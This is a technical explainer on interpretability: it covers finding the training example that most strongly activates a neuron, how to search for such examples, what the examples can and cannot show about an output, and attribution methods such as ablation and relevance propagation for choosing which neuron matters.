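# Explaining a neural network's output with the training example that most strongly activates a neuron

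## What the method does and what it claims

A neural network computes its output through thousands or millions of unlabeled intermediate numbers. One way to explain an output is to pick one of the units that compute these numbers, find the training example that activates it most strongly, and show that example to the user as context. Suppose an image classifier labels a new photograph "zebra". The method takes a unit that was active at the time and searches the training photographs for the one that activates it most, say a zebra standing side-on in dry grass. The user sees this photograph next to the new one and its label.

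Researchers still rely on such examples. *LINE* (2026), a system that names units in image networks, compares its names with the images that activate each unit most. *ADAG* (2026) has a language model read text excerpts on which a unit activates and describe what activates it. Such examples are appealing because a photograph or a sentence is easier to understand than a number, and finding one requires no change to the network. It is harder to say how much the example explains the label "zebra".

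### Neurons, activations and top examples

A neuron is one unit of a network, and it turns its inputs into a single number. The number it produces for a given input is its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. A neuron receives the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer and multiplies them by its weights, which are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It adds the results to get 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

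During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large set of training examples, such as images or texts. After training, the weights stay fixed, so a neuron's activation depends only on the input.

In image networks, "neuron" can mean two things. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the whole image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map or channel. Feucht and Bau call the whole channel a neuron and note that some researchers reserve the word for a single position within it.

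In a language model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word, the neurons in question usually belong to an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; "feed-forward layer" is another name for it). The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, $x$, and the MLP layer transforms that list. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as a sum over its neurons, which without the constant terms is

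$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ holds the weights going into neuron $i$, and $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU, so $\phi(x \cdot k_i)$ is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies the list $v_i$ by this activation and adds the result to the layer's output. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as $x$ has numbers.

The top example of a neuron is the input, among those searched, on which its activation is highest:

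$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in D} a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$ and $D$ is the search corpus, the data that somebody actually searched. The search corpus may be the training set, a sample of it, or a substitute such as a set of test images. This sounds like a technicality, but several of the best-known studies did not search the training set at all.

A top example differs from a prototype, which is a stored example, or part of one, that a network compares with new inputs as part of its computation. Only specially built networks have prototypes. The classifier does not use the photograph of the zebra in dry grass this way, so deleting it from the disk after training would not change any of the labels the classifier produces.

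### Explaining one output and explaining a neuron

In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) call an explanation local if it concerns the network's prediction on an individual input, and global if it concerns the network as a whole, with some cases in between. For example, a local explanation might identify which pixels of a photograph raised the score for "zebra", while a global one might describe how strongly the network's zebra predictions depend on stripes in general. The pattern a neuron responds to most strongly counts as global in their scheme, because it is a property of the neuron and doesn't depend on the particular input.

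The zebra explanation therefore uses a global fact about the neuron to explain a single output. The formula for the top example includes neither the user's photograph nor the label "zebra", so the same zebra in dry grass comes up for every input on which someone picks this neuron, such as a striped deckchair that the network has mislabelled. Only the choice of neuron ties the explanation to a particular output. Other ways of explaining by example start from the input. Zhang and colleagues describe showing the known example whose activations in a hidden layer are closest to the input's, or the training example whose removal would most change the prediction.

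### Three claims in one picture

A user who sees a training photograph beside a label will probably take it as a reason for the label. Read that way, the photograph carries three separate claims:

1. The neuron affected this output. With a different activation there, "zebra" would have come out more or less probable.
2. The example shows what the neuron did here. Whatever drives the neuron in the training photograph also drove it in the new one.
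3. The example caused the neuron to become what it is. Without that photograph, training would have produced a noticeably different neuron.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and finding the top example establishes none of them.

In the MLP formula, a neuron's activation depends on $k_i$, while its effect on the output also depends on $v_i$ and on every later layer. The search for a top example doesn't use $v_i$, so it could find a neuron that responds strongly to stripes but has almost no effect on whether the network outputs "zebra" or "horse". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested descriptions of features in language models by steering, which means forcing a feature's activation up or down and observing the output. Descriptions based on activating inputs failed to capture the feature's causal effect on the output.

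It is doubtful for a different reason that the example shows what the neuron did on the new photograph. The training photograph contains stripes, four legs, dry grass and sky, and the search does not reveal which of these the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* objects that dataset examples in general mix the causes of a neuron's response with things that merely accompany those causes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls highly activating examples the simplest method available and traces many of its faults to the same problem, that it yields correlations. One can go further by changing the picture. *LINE* uses an image generator to remove only the named object from a photograph, then compares the neuron's activation before and after.

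The claim about origins has the least support. The search runs after training and ranks inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron. Thousands of other striped animals may have shaped the neuron's weights, and the top example may simply be the clearest image of one. An image that was not in the training data can also rank first, even though it had no effect on the weights. An example's influence is how much the trained network would change if that example were missing from the training data, and it has to be calculated separately.

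### From preferred stimuli to top examples

Neuroscientists asked which stimulus most strongly activates a cell long before anyone asked this of artificial networks. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) recounts how evidence built up over the first half of the twentieth century that brain cells respond selectively, and how experiments on the visual cortex of cats became central to the idea that specialised cells cluster in particular regions. If some cells respond to edges, and cells further along the pathway respond to shapes, a cell at the end might respond to one person. The name for such a cell, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In it, a neurosurgeon cures a patient's troubled relationship with his mother by removing the cells that encode her, then moves on to grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist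 Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea, which he called "gnostic units". *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Gross's definition of a grandmother cell as one that responds only to a specific, complex and meaningful stimulus.

Barwich treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure. The concept described what a cell responds to, and people mistook that description for an explanation, though nobody could offer a mechanism. Anyone who looks at a neuron's top example can make the same mistake.

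Later recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes revealed highly selective cells, but also showed that a single picture can mislead about what a cell responds to. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" responded to different pictures of the actress. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow alone, and did not respond when Aniston appeared beside Brad Pitt. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. It warns that any of the unresponsive neurons might have responded if the patients had seen the right concept. A preferred stimulus is therefore only the best of those shown, and the same limit applies to a top example found by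 searching a corpus.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) gave an early description of the method for artificial networks, which is to find the samples "from either the training or the test set" that most strongly activate a given unit. Erhan and colleagues noted that it was unclear how many samples to keep, how to work out what the samples have in common, and which part of each sample was responsible for the activation. They then turned to synthesising an input from scratch.

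Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), inspired by the idea of the grandmother cell, trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They found a neuron that distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, where answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. To show what the neuron responded to, they displayed the 48 test images that activated it most strongly. The test set held 37,000 pictures from two other collections, so none of the displayed images were frames the network had trained on. They also removed every training image in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, and the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Face images as a group evidently mattered, but the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered or whether any single one did.

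Two papers from November 2013 made the display of top images familiar. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) proposed using a single unit as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million rectangular regions, sorted them, discarded regions that overlapped a higher-scoring one, and displayed the 16 best. They wrote that the method "directly shows what the network learned". The regions came from the whole test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection for object detection. They had trained the network first on ImageNet, a much larger set of labelled photographs, and then on the other part of the PASCAL collection. They checked for leakage between the two collections and found 38 near-duplicates among 4,952 test images. Their pictures therefore show how a unit responds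 to almost entirely new material, and reveal almost nothing about which training images shaped it. One of the six units they displayed responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots (later writers would call it polysemantic). A single top example for that unit shows either a dog or some dots, and the unit may well be responding to the other in the input being explained.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine images that most strongly activated each feature map of a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They refer in the introduction to patterns from the training set, but the images in the main display come from the validation set, which the network had not trained on. Beside each image they put a reconstruction of the parts that had activated the feature map. In one case the nine images seemed to have little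 in common, but the reconstructions showed that the feature map responded to the grass in the background, not to the foreground objects that a user with only the photographs would have guessed.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across test images and recorded what changed. On a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. In this case, the most active neuron was a poor guide to what the output depended on. They searched the training set only to follow how each feature map's strongest response developed during training. The picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different training image had begun to produce the strongest response. These changes make it harder to claim that the final top image formed the neuron, though they don't rule it out.

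In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) extended the method to the MLP neurons of a transformer language model, and this time they searched the model's real training set. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, 65,536 in all, and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and computed their activations on every prefix of every training sentence. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes that most strongly activated each neuron and noted any pattern that at least three of the prefixes shared. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average.

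A neuron normally responds to several patterns. One neuron in the fifth layer responded mostly to text ending in "press", and the 25 examples that activate it most include both "The player is able to press" and "At the post-match press". The method could easily explain an output about a press conference with an example about pressing buttons.

The study also shows how little it means that a neuron was active. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the word that any single neuron in it promoted most. In the upper layers, the word a neuron most promoted matched the next word of its top example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. The link between top examples and outputs in these layers is therefore real, but it is weak evidence about any given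 neuron.

Geva and colleagues say they assume that the patterns a neuron stores come from the model's training examples, and they do not test this. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that Geva and colleagues obtained their activations by running training examples through an already trained model, whereas its own approach rewrites a trained linear layer directly as a function of its training data. Geva and colleagues also did not offer their top examples as reasons for particular outputs. They aimed to understand how transformers work, and they state that they "do not interpret individual predictions".

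## Searching the data for a neuron's strongest example

Before anyone can use a top example to explain an output, somebody has to find it. The search works in much the same way on image networks and language models:

1. Fix the neuron and decide which number counts as its activation.
2. Choose a rule that reduces the neuron's response to one number per input. The neuron produces a separate activation at each position in an image, or at each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so the rule usually takes the maximum or the mean.
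3. Run every input in the search corpus through the trained network.
4. Keep a running list of the $k$ inputs with the highest numbers so far.
5. Remove near-duplicates from the list.
6. Crop each remaining input to the part of the image or text that produced the activation.

### A network small enough to search by hand

Suppose a tiny network receives three numbers for each image, which measure from 0 to 1 how much stripes, grass and wheels it contains. Two of its neurons are

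$$A = \max(0,\ 3 \cdot \text{stripes} + \text{grass} - 1)$$

$$B = \max(0,\ 2 \cdot \text{grass} + 2 \cdot \text{wheels} - 1)$$

The training data consist of five images:

| Training image | Stripes | Grass | Wheels | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, zebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| T2, striped truck | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| T3, tractor in a field | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.6 |
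| T4, horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| T5, striped shirt | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

For the zebra, neuron A computes 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 2.5. Each neuron gives only one number per image here, so the search can skip step 2.

With $k = 2$, the list for neuron B starts with the zebra (0.6) and the truck (0.8). The tractor (2.6) replaces the zebra, the horse (1.0) replaces the truck, and the shirt (0) leaves the list unchanged. The top example for B is therefore the tractor in a field, T3. The same procedure gives the zebra, T1, as the top example for A, with the striped truck second. Keeping the truck is useful because it scores 2.0 without any grass, which a user could not have guessed from the zebra alone.

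Neuron A outputs 0 for both the tractor and the horse. If the corpus contained only those two images, they would tie, and the "top example" would be whichever the program read first. A search should therefore discard inputs on which the neuron is inactive, even if that leaves some neurons with no example.

### One number per input

The top-ranked input can depend on whether activations are summarized by their maximum or their mean. For example, in a channel with a 3 × 3 grid of activations, a photograph with a small zebra in one corner might produce 9 at one position and 0 at the other eight, while a photograph of striped wallpaper might produce 3 everywhere. The zebra ranks first by maximum (9 versus 3), but the wallpaper ranks first by mean (3 versus 1). The maximum suits a neuron that responds to something small, and its position is where to crop in step 6.

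Searches of language models commonly score a text by the neuron's highest activation on any of its tokens. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this score for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Longer texts tend to score higher because they contain more tokens that could activate the neuron strongly. Choi and colleagues limited this effect by cutting every text to at most 95 tokens, including a fixed 30-token opening that the chat model expects.

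A simpler rule is to compare activations at one fixed position in each segment of text. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, a search of the closely related base model, used segments of 128 tokens and ranked them by the activation on the 96th token, ignoring stronger activations elsewhere in the segment. This keeps the bookkeeping simple and guarantees text on both sides of the token, but it compares only one position for every 128 tokens the network processes.

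### How many examples to keep and how much of each to show

A user may see only one example, but storing more is useful because they can correct the impression that the first one gives, as the striped truck does for neuron A. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 top examples barely improved descriptions of what a neuron responds to. It also uses a method that stores the 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 at random, which gives a broader picture than the 15 strongest would.

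The other reason is that near-duplicates take up places on the list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed near-identical documents from its training data and deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. A line that appears six times in every group survives this filter, and its copies could fill a list of 20. If the program removes the copies only at the end, it has already discarded the examples that should have replaced them. It therefore has to keep more examples than it will show or check for duplicates as it goes.

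One long document can also take up several places in a list if the neuron responds strongly at several points in it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for looking at neurons in language models, limits each text to one place in a list of 16. Girshick and colleagues used their overlap rule for the same purpose with image regions. They also chose not to average their top regions into one picture, because an average would blur together the different things a unit responds to.

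A unit in a convolutional network can respond only to a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field, so cropping the image to that patch is straightforward in principle. In the later layers, though, this removes little of the image. The units that Girshick and colleagues displayed had receptive fields of 195 × 195 pixels in a 227 × 227 image, or about 74% of its area.

In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation on a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses this to shorten its examples. For each neuron, it takes the 20 strongest of 10,000 texts and cuts words from the beginning of each for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its original activation. Running the shortened text through the network confirms that it is enough to produce most of the response. *Exploring Llama 3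 8B MLP neurons* instead uses a fixed window, which shows 32 tokens before the one that activated the neuron and 31 after it. The later tokens make the passage easier to read but cannot have affected the activation, and the window may leave out earlier words that did.

### Negative activations

A neuron with ReLU never outputs less than zero, so its highest activations are the only extreme ones. Many current language models use gated neurons instead, which multiply two numbers. In the SwiGLU version, which both Llama 3 and the open model OLMo use, the activation is

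$$a(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and never falls below about −0.28. If the first product is 4 and the second is −3, the activation is about −11.8. The neuron multiplies its output weights by the activation, so a strongly negative activation affects the model's output as much as a strongly positive one, but in the opposite direction. A list of the highest activations omits all the strongly negative ones.

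Choi and colleagues therefore kept separate lists of the most positive and most negative examples. The two lists are often related. One neuron's most negative examples are about the Pacific Northwest and mention Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive ones include "the eastern sierra" and beers "from the east coast".

Even two lists can miss a pattern. When both products are negative, the activation is positive but usually small (−1 and −3 give about 0.8), so these cases rarely reach the top of a list that also includes cases where both products are positive. Gerstner and Schütze therefore keep separate lists for all four combinations of signs. Their example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again". Where both products are positive, its strongest examples follow no obvious pattern, and the top two are on the word "door" and the end of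 "volcanoes". Where both are negative, which happens 17% of the time, the strongest examples are mostly places where "again" would be a natural next word, such as after "once". A user who saw only the example with the highest activation would get the one with "door" and miss this pattern.

### Storage and computing time

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Saving every activation on 10 million tokens, at 2 bytes each, would take

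$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 458{,}752 \times 2 \approx 9.2 \text{ terabytes}$$

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and 15.6 trillion for the largest model. Saving every activation on 15 trillion tokens would take about 14 million terabytes.

The running list makes this unnecessary. An entry needs only the activation (4 bytes) and the position of the token in the corpus (8 bytes, since 4 bytes could number only about 4.3 billion positions). The program can look up the text afterwards. With 20 entries per neuron, the lists take

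$$458{,}752 \times 20 \times 12 \approx 110 \text{ megabytes}$$

and they stay that size however much text the program searches. Separate lists for all four combinations of signs would bring the total to 440 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

Computing time is the main constraint. Training a model takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) calls this the standard approximation and uses it to estimate $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Running text through the network accounts for about 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The other 4 are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which a search doesn't need. Searching this model's whole training set would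 therefore take about a third of the training compute, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

The search in *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* covered 4 million segments, or 512 million tokens, in about 12 hours on a single A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. At that speed, searching 15 trillion tokens would take the same processor about 40 years. Meta could spread the work over thousands of processors, but few people outside the largest companies could.

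One pass through the corpus can find the strongest example for every neuron, so searching for all 458,752 takes little more computation than searching for one in the last layer. But the results go out of date whenever the network's weights change. Researchers must also repeat the search when they replace neurons with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the network's activations that a second trained network finds, each meant to represent one concept. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that each new sparse autoencoder requires another run through the corpus and another search for examples.

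### Which data to search

Only a search of the whole training set can establish which training example activates a neuron most. Outsiders usually can't do this search, because most developers do not release their training data. Meta's paper identifies its sources only as "a variety of data sources", with much of the text coming from the web. It gives the final mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo partly because its training data are public, but they searched only a random sample of about 20 million tokens, in 45,734 texts.

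A sample of the real training data has the right mixture of material, but it will probably miss the top example. If the training set has $N$ inputs and the random sample has $n$, the chance that the sample contains the strongest one is $n/N$, and the strongest input in the sample has an expected rank of

$$\frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

in the full set. Take each token position as an input. The best of 10 million positions from a 15-trillion-token corpus would rank about 1.5 millionth on average. That still puts it in the top ten-millionth of the corpus, so it may be a good example of what activates the neuron. It is almost certainly not the training example that activates the neuron most, and a caption that calls it that is wrong. In the toy network, a random sample of three images includes the zebra 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the top example for neuron A is usually the striped truck.

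Several of the early image studies searched held-out data, which developers set aside from training. Held-out data can't show which training examples shaped a neuron, but if a held-out image strongly activates the neuron, the reason can't be that the network memorised that image.

When a language model's training data is undisclosed, researchers usually search a substitute corpus. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because Meta had not released the model's training data. FineWeb-Edu is a poor match for Llama 3, whose training mixture was 17% code. A neuron that responds mostly to code may still get a top example from FineWeb-Edu, but it will only be the educational page that activated the neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues combined web text with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots, because the model they studied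 was trained on web text and then turned into a chat model. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the largest activations in different models, mixes formal writing, web pages, code and several languages so that no single kind of text dominates the maxima. Such a mixture makes models easier to compare, though it matches none of their training sets.

Many of the examples that people see come from small corpora used in place of the full training data. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of language models, lists the corpus beside each feature. For one set of Llama-3.1-8B features, the corpus is 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, taken from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens. The strongest example in such a small corpus may activate the feature only weakly, especially if the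 feature responds to something rare. The choice of corpus can also change what a neuron appears to respond to. A caption should therefore name the corpus and its size. It could read "the strongest example in 3 million tokens of web text" rather than "the training example behind this answer", which would be false.

### The privacy of training records

The training set is the best corpus for supporting a claim about training, but it is also the riskiest to display. If a hospital's classifier explains its output with a patient's scan from the training set, it reveals both the scan and the patient's presence in the data, which can be sensitive on its own. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) describes how researchers in 2008 used aggregate figures from the US National Institutes of Health to tell whether a person's DNA was part of a genetic dataset. It also shows that even explanations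 that contain no training records, such as those that mark the important parts of an input, leak some information about the training data. There is therefore a trade-off between making a model's decisions transparent and protecting the people in its data.

Explanations that show whole records are more exposed to privacy attacks. *SoK* (2023), a review of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, calls them highly vulnerable to attacks that test whether a record was in the training set. When someone submits a training record, the explanation is likely to include that record. The review also describes an attack that uses each revealed record to find more. On high-dimensional data, where each record contains many numbers, the attack recovered most of the training set.

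These results apply only partly to top examples. The attacks exploit explanation methods that search for relevant training records separately for each input, so new inputs keep revealing new records. A neuron's top examples are fixed, so an attacker can see at most $k$ records per neuron. For Llama-3.1-8B with 20 examples per neuron, that limit is still 9.2 million passages. The search also selects extreme cases, which in a small medical or financial dataset may be the people who are easiest to recognise.

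Filtering personal information out of the training data helps only partly. Meta removed websites with large amounts of personal information from the Llama 3 corpus, but a filter that works on whole websites can miss a single address on an otherwise ordinary page. Searching a public corpus instead avoids revealing anything about the training set, but the developer then can't suggest that the network learned from the example shown.

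### Inputs that beat the whole corpus

Even a search of all the training data finds only the strongest input that happens to exist in them. In the toy network, the zebra gives neuron A an activation of 2.5, but an input of (1, 1, 0) would give 3. In general,

$$\max_{x \in D} a(x) \le \max_{x} a(x)$$

where the right-hand side covers every possible input. The top example provides a lower bound on how strongly the neuron can respond, and the search does not reveal how far below the true maximum that bound lies.

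One way to find out is to construct inputs. Erhan and colleagues wrote that they had restricted themselves "needlessly" to existing data. They started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them in whatever direction raised the activation. They kept the overall size of the input fixed, because otherwise making the numbers larger would often be enough to raise the activation. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. Text is harder to construct this way because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts.

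De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of the model they wanted to study, Qwen3.6-27B, to write such texts. The copy receives a direction in the original model's activations and writes a passage, and training rewards it when the passage produces activations close to that direction. They then generated eight passages for each of 512 sparse autoencoder features that the copy had not trained on, and compared the best of the eight with the strongest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The best generated passage exceeded the corpus maximum for 31% of the features and reached at least half of it for 78%.

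The top example in a corpus of that size therefore often activates a feature less strongly than other text could. The generated passages don't reliably reach the true maximum either. For about 69% of the features, the corpus example was at least as strong, and for 11%, none of the eight passages activated the feature at all. Even with 64 attempts, 6.5% of the features still did not activate. Most of these failures involved features that are rare in the corpus or depend on position. The writing model failed on 29% of the features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those related to topics.

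Ten million tokens is also a small corpus. In a separate test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues took the model's activations on ordinary passages and looked for other texts that would reproduce them. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. The best match in the corpus scored 0.60, while a single generated passage averaged 0.80. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. If that rate continued, the corpus score would reach 0.80 after eight more doublings, at about 2.6 billion tokens. A search on that scale would probably lower the 31%, although nobody has measured by how much.

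Stronger examples are not always more useful. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept out of ten after reading eight texts for each direction. It succeeded 96% of the time with generated texts and 61% with texts from the corpus, so here the weaker examples, those from the corpus, were less informative. With sparse autoencoder features, however, examples from the corpus led to better descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the generated passages were too alike. A measure of how many texts in a set are effectively distinct gave 2.2 for eight generated passages and 2.9 for eight from the corpus.

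## Choosing a neuron that mattered to this output

The search finds a top example for every neuron, so anyone explaining an output still has to decide which neuron's example to show. Choosing the neuron with the highest activation on the input is unreliable, because a very active neuron may have had little effect on the output, or may even have lowered it.

Suppose the toy network from the previous section computes a zebra score from its two neurons:

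$$\text{zebra score} = 2A - 0.5B$$

A new photograph, perhaps of a zebra half hidden behind a jeep, has values of 0.5 for stripes, 1 for grass and 0.4 for wheels. Neuron A outputs 3 × 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, neuron B outputs 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.8, and the zebra score is 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1.

| Neuron | Activation | Contribution to the zebra score | Top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | +3.0 | T1, zebra |
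| B | 1.8 | −0.9 | T3, tractor in a field |

B is the more active neuron, so choosing by activation would mean explaining the label "zebra" with a photograph of a tractor, even though B made that label less likely. Choosing by contribution selects A and the photograph of a zebra.

Different neurons' activations are not on a common scale. If the weights and the constant inside neuron A were doubled, and its weight in the zebra score were halved from 2 to 1, A's activation on the new photograph would rise to 3.0 and A would become the more active neuron, but every image's zebra score would stay the same.

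### Measuring contribution

Ablation is the most direct way to measure a contribution. One replaces the neuron's activation $a$ with another value $a_0$, runs the rest of the network again and records how far the output $f$ moves:

$$c = f(a) - f(a_0)$$

Setting $a_0 = 0$ gives the +3.0 and −0.9 in the table. But some neurons almost never output zero on real inputs, and setting them to zero can put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach. Researchers therefore often use the neuron's average activation instead. Over the five training images, A averages 1.18 and B averages 1.0, so the contributions shrink to 2 × (1.5 − 1.18) = +0.64 and −0.5 × (1.8 − 1.0) = −0.40. Both values for A are correct, since +3.0 is its contribution relative to no activation and +0.64 is its contribution relative to its average activation.

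The drawback of ablation is that it needs a separate run for each neuron, so ranking all of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons at a single token would take 458,752 runs.

Multiplying activation by gradient is much cheaper. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network calculates it for every neuron at once. The estimate is

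$$c \approx (a - a_0)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives A's exact contribution to the zebra score, because the score changes at a constant rate as A changes, but the method fails when the rate varies. Suppose the network turns its score $s$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The new photograph's score of 2.1 becomes a probability of 0.89. Setting A to zero would reduce this to 0.29, so A contributed 0.60. But the curve is flattening near 0.89, and the gradient with respect to A is 0.19. Multiplying this by A's activation of 1.5 gives an estimated contribution of 0.29, less than half the true one.

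The error can be far worse in a real network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested the estimate on sentences like "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". They replaced activations inside the model with those from a sentence in which the two people had swapped roles, then compared the resulting change in the output with the change the gradient predicted. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the gradient was useless there. The test covered the output of whole MLP layers, not single neurons.

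Integrated gradients, a third method, deals with the flattening curve by averaging the gradient over $n$ steps between $a_0$ and $a$:

$$c \approx (a - a_0)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|_{a_0 + \frac{i}{n}(a - a_0)}$$

For neuron A, ten steps give 0.58, close to the true 0.60, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. But ten steps take ten backward passes instead of one. Moving each neuron separately would take even longer than ablation, so practical versions move many numbers at once, for example by changing the input gradually so that all the neurons change with it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe three versions for neurons inside a network. These versions can give different scores, and they need not keep the original method's guarantees, such as contributions that add up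 to the change in the output.

Relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. It treats the output's score as a quantity to divide among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to what each one added, and then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the share that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

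where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them and $z_j$ is the sum of everything that $j$ received. In the toy network, A added 3.0 to a score of 2.1, so its relevance is (3.0 / 2.1) × 2.1 = 3.0, the same as its contribution under ablation. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and a single backward pass is enough.

Transformers contain operations that this division can't handle, so the method needs extra rules. A "half rule" handles gated neurons. In the previous section's example, the two products were 4 and −3 and the activation was about −11.8. Crediting each product with the whole activation would count it twice, for a total of −23.6, so the rule credits each with half of it. Other rules treat the attention weights, which control how much one token draws on another, as fixed numbers.

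With rules of this kind, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP layers from 0.006 to 0.956, though the improvement was smaller for attention layers. The method also requires choosing suitable rules for each type of network, and its result is still an estimate. A sensible approach is to rank all the neurons with a method that takes little compute, then ablate the top candidates to check that the output changes.

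### Choosing examples by relevance

The same scores can also determine which example to show. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) does this for image networks. Its method ranks the channels in a layer by their relevance to the output, picks one, and passes only that channel's relevance back to the pixels. This produces a map of the parts of the image behind that channel's contribution.

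The toy network shows why it helps to follow one neuron at a time. Ordinary relevance propagation gives 3.0 to stripes, 1.0 to grass and −0.4 to wheels, and the constants inside the neurons account for the remaining −1.5. The 1.0 for grass is the sum of +2.0 through neuron A and −1.0 through neuron B. Following A alone gives 3.0 for stripes and 2.0 for grass, so the combined figure understates how much grass contributed through A.

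To find an example for the channel, Achtibat and colleagues search for the image on which it was most relevant, not the one on which it was most active:

$$x^{*}_{y} = \arg\max_{x \in D} R(x \mid y)$$

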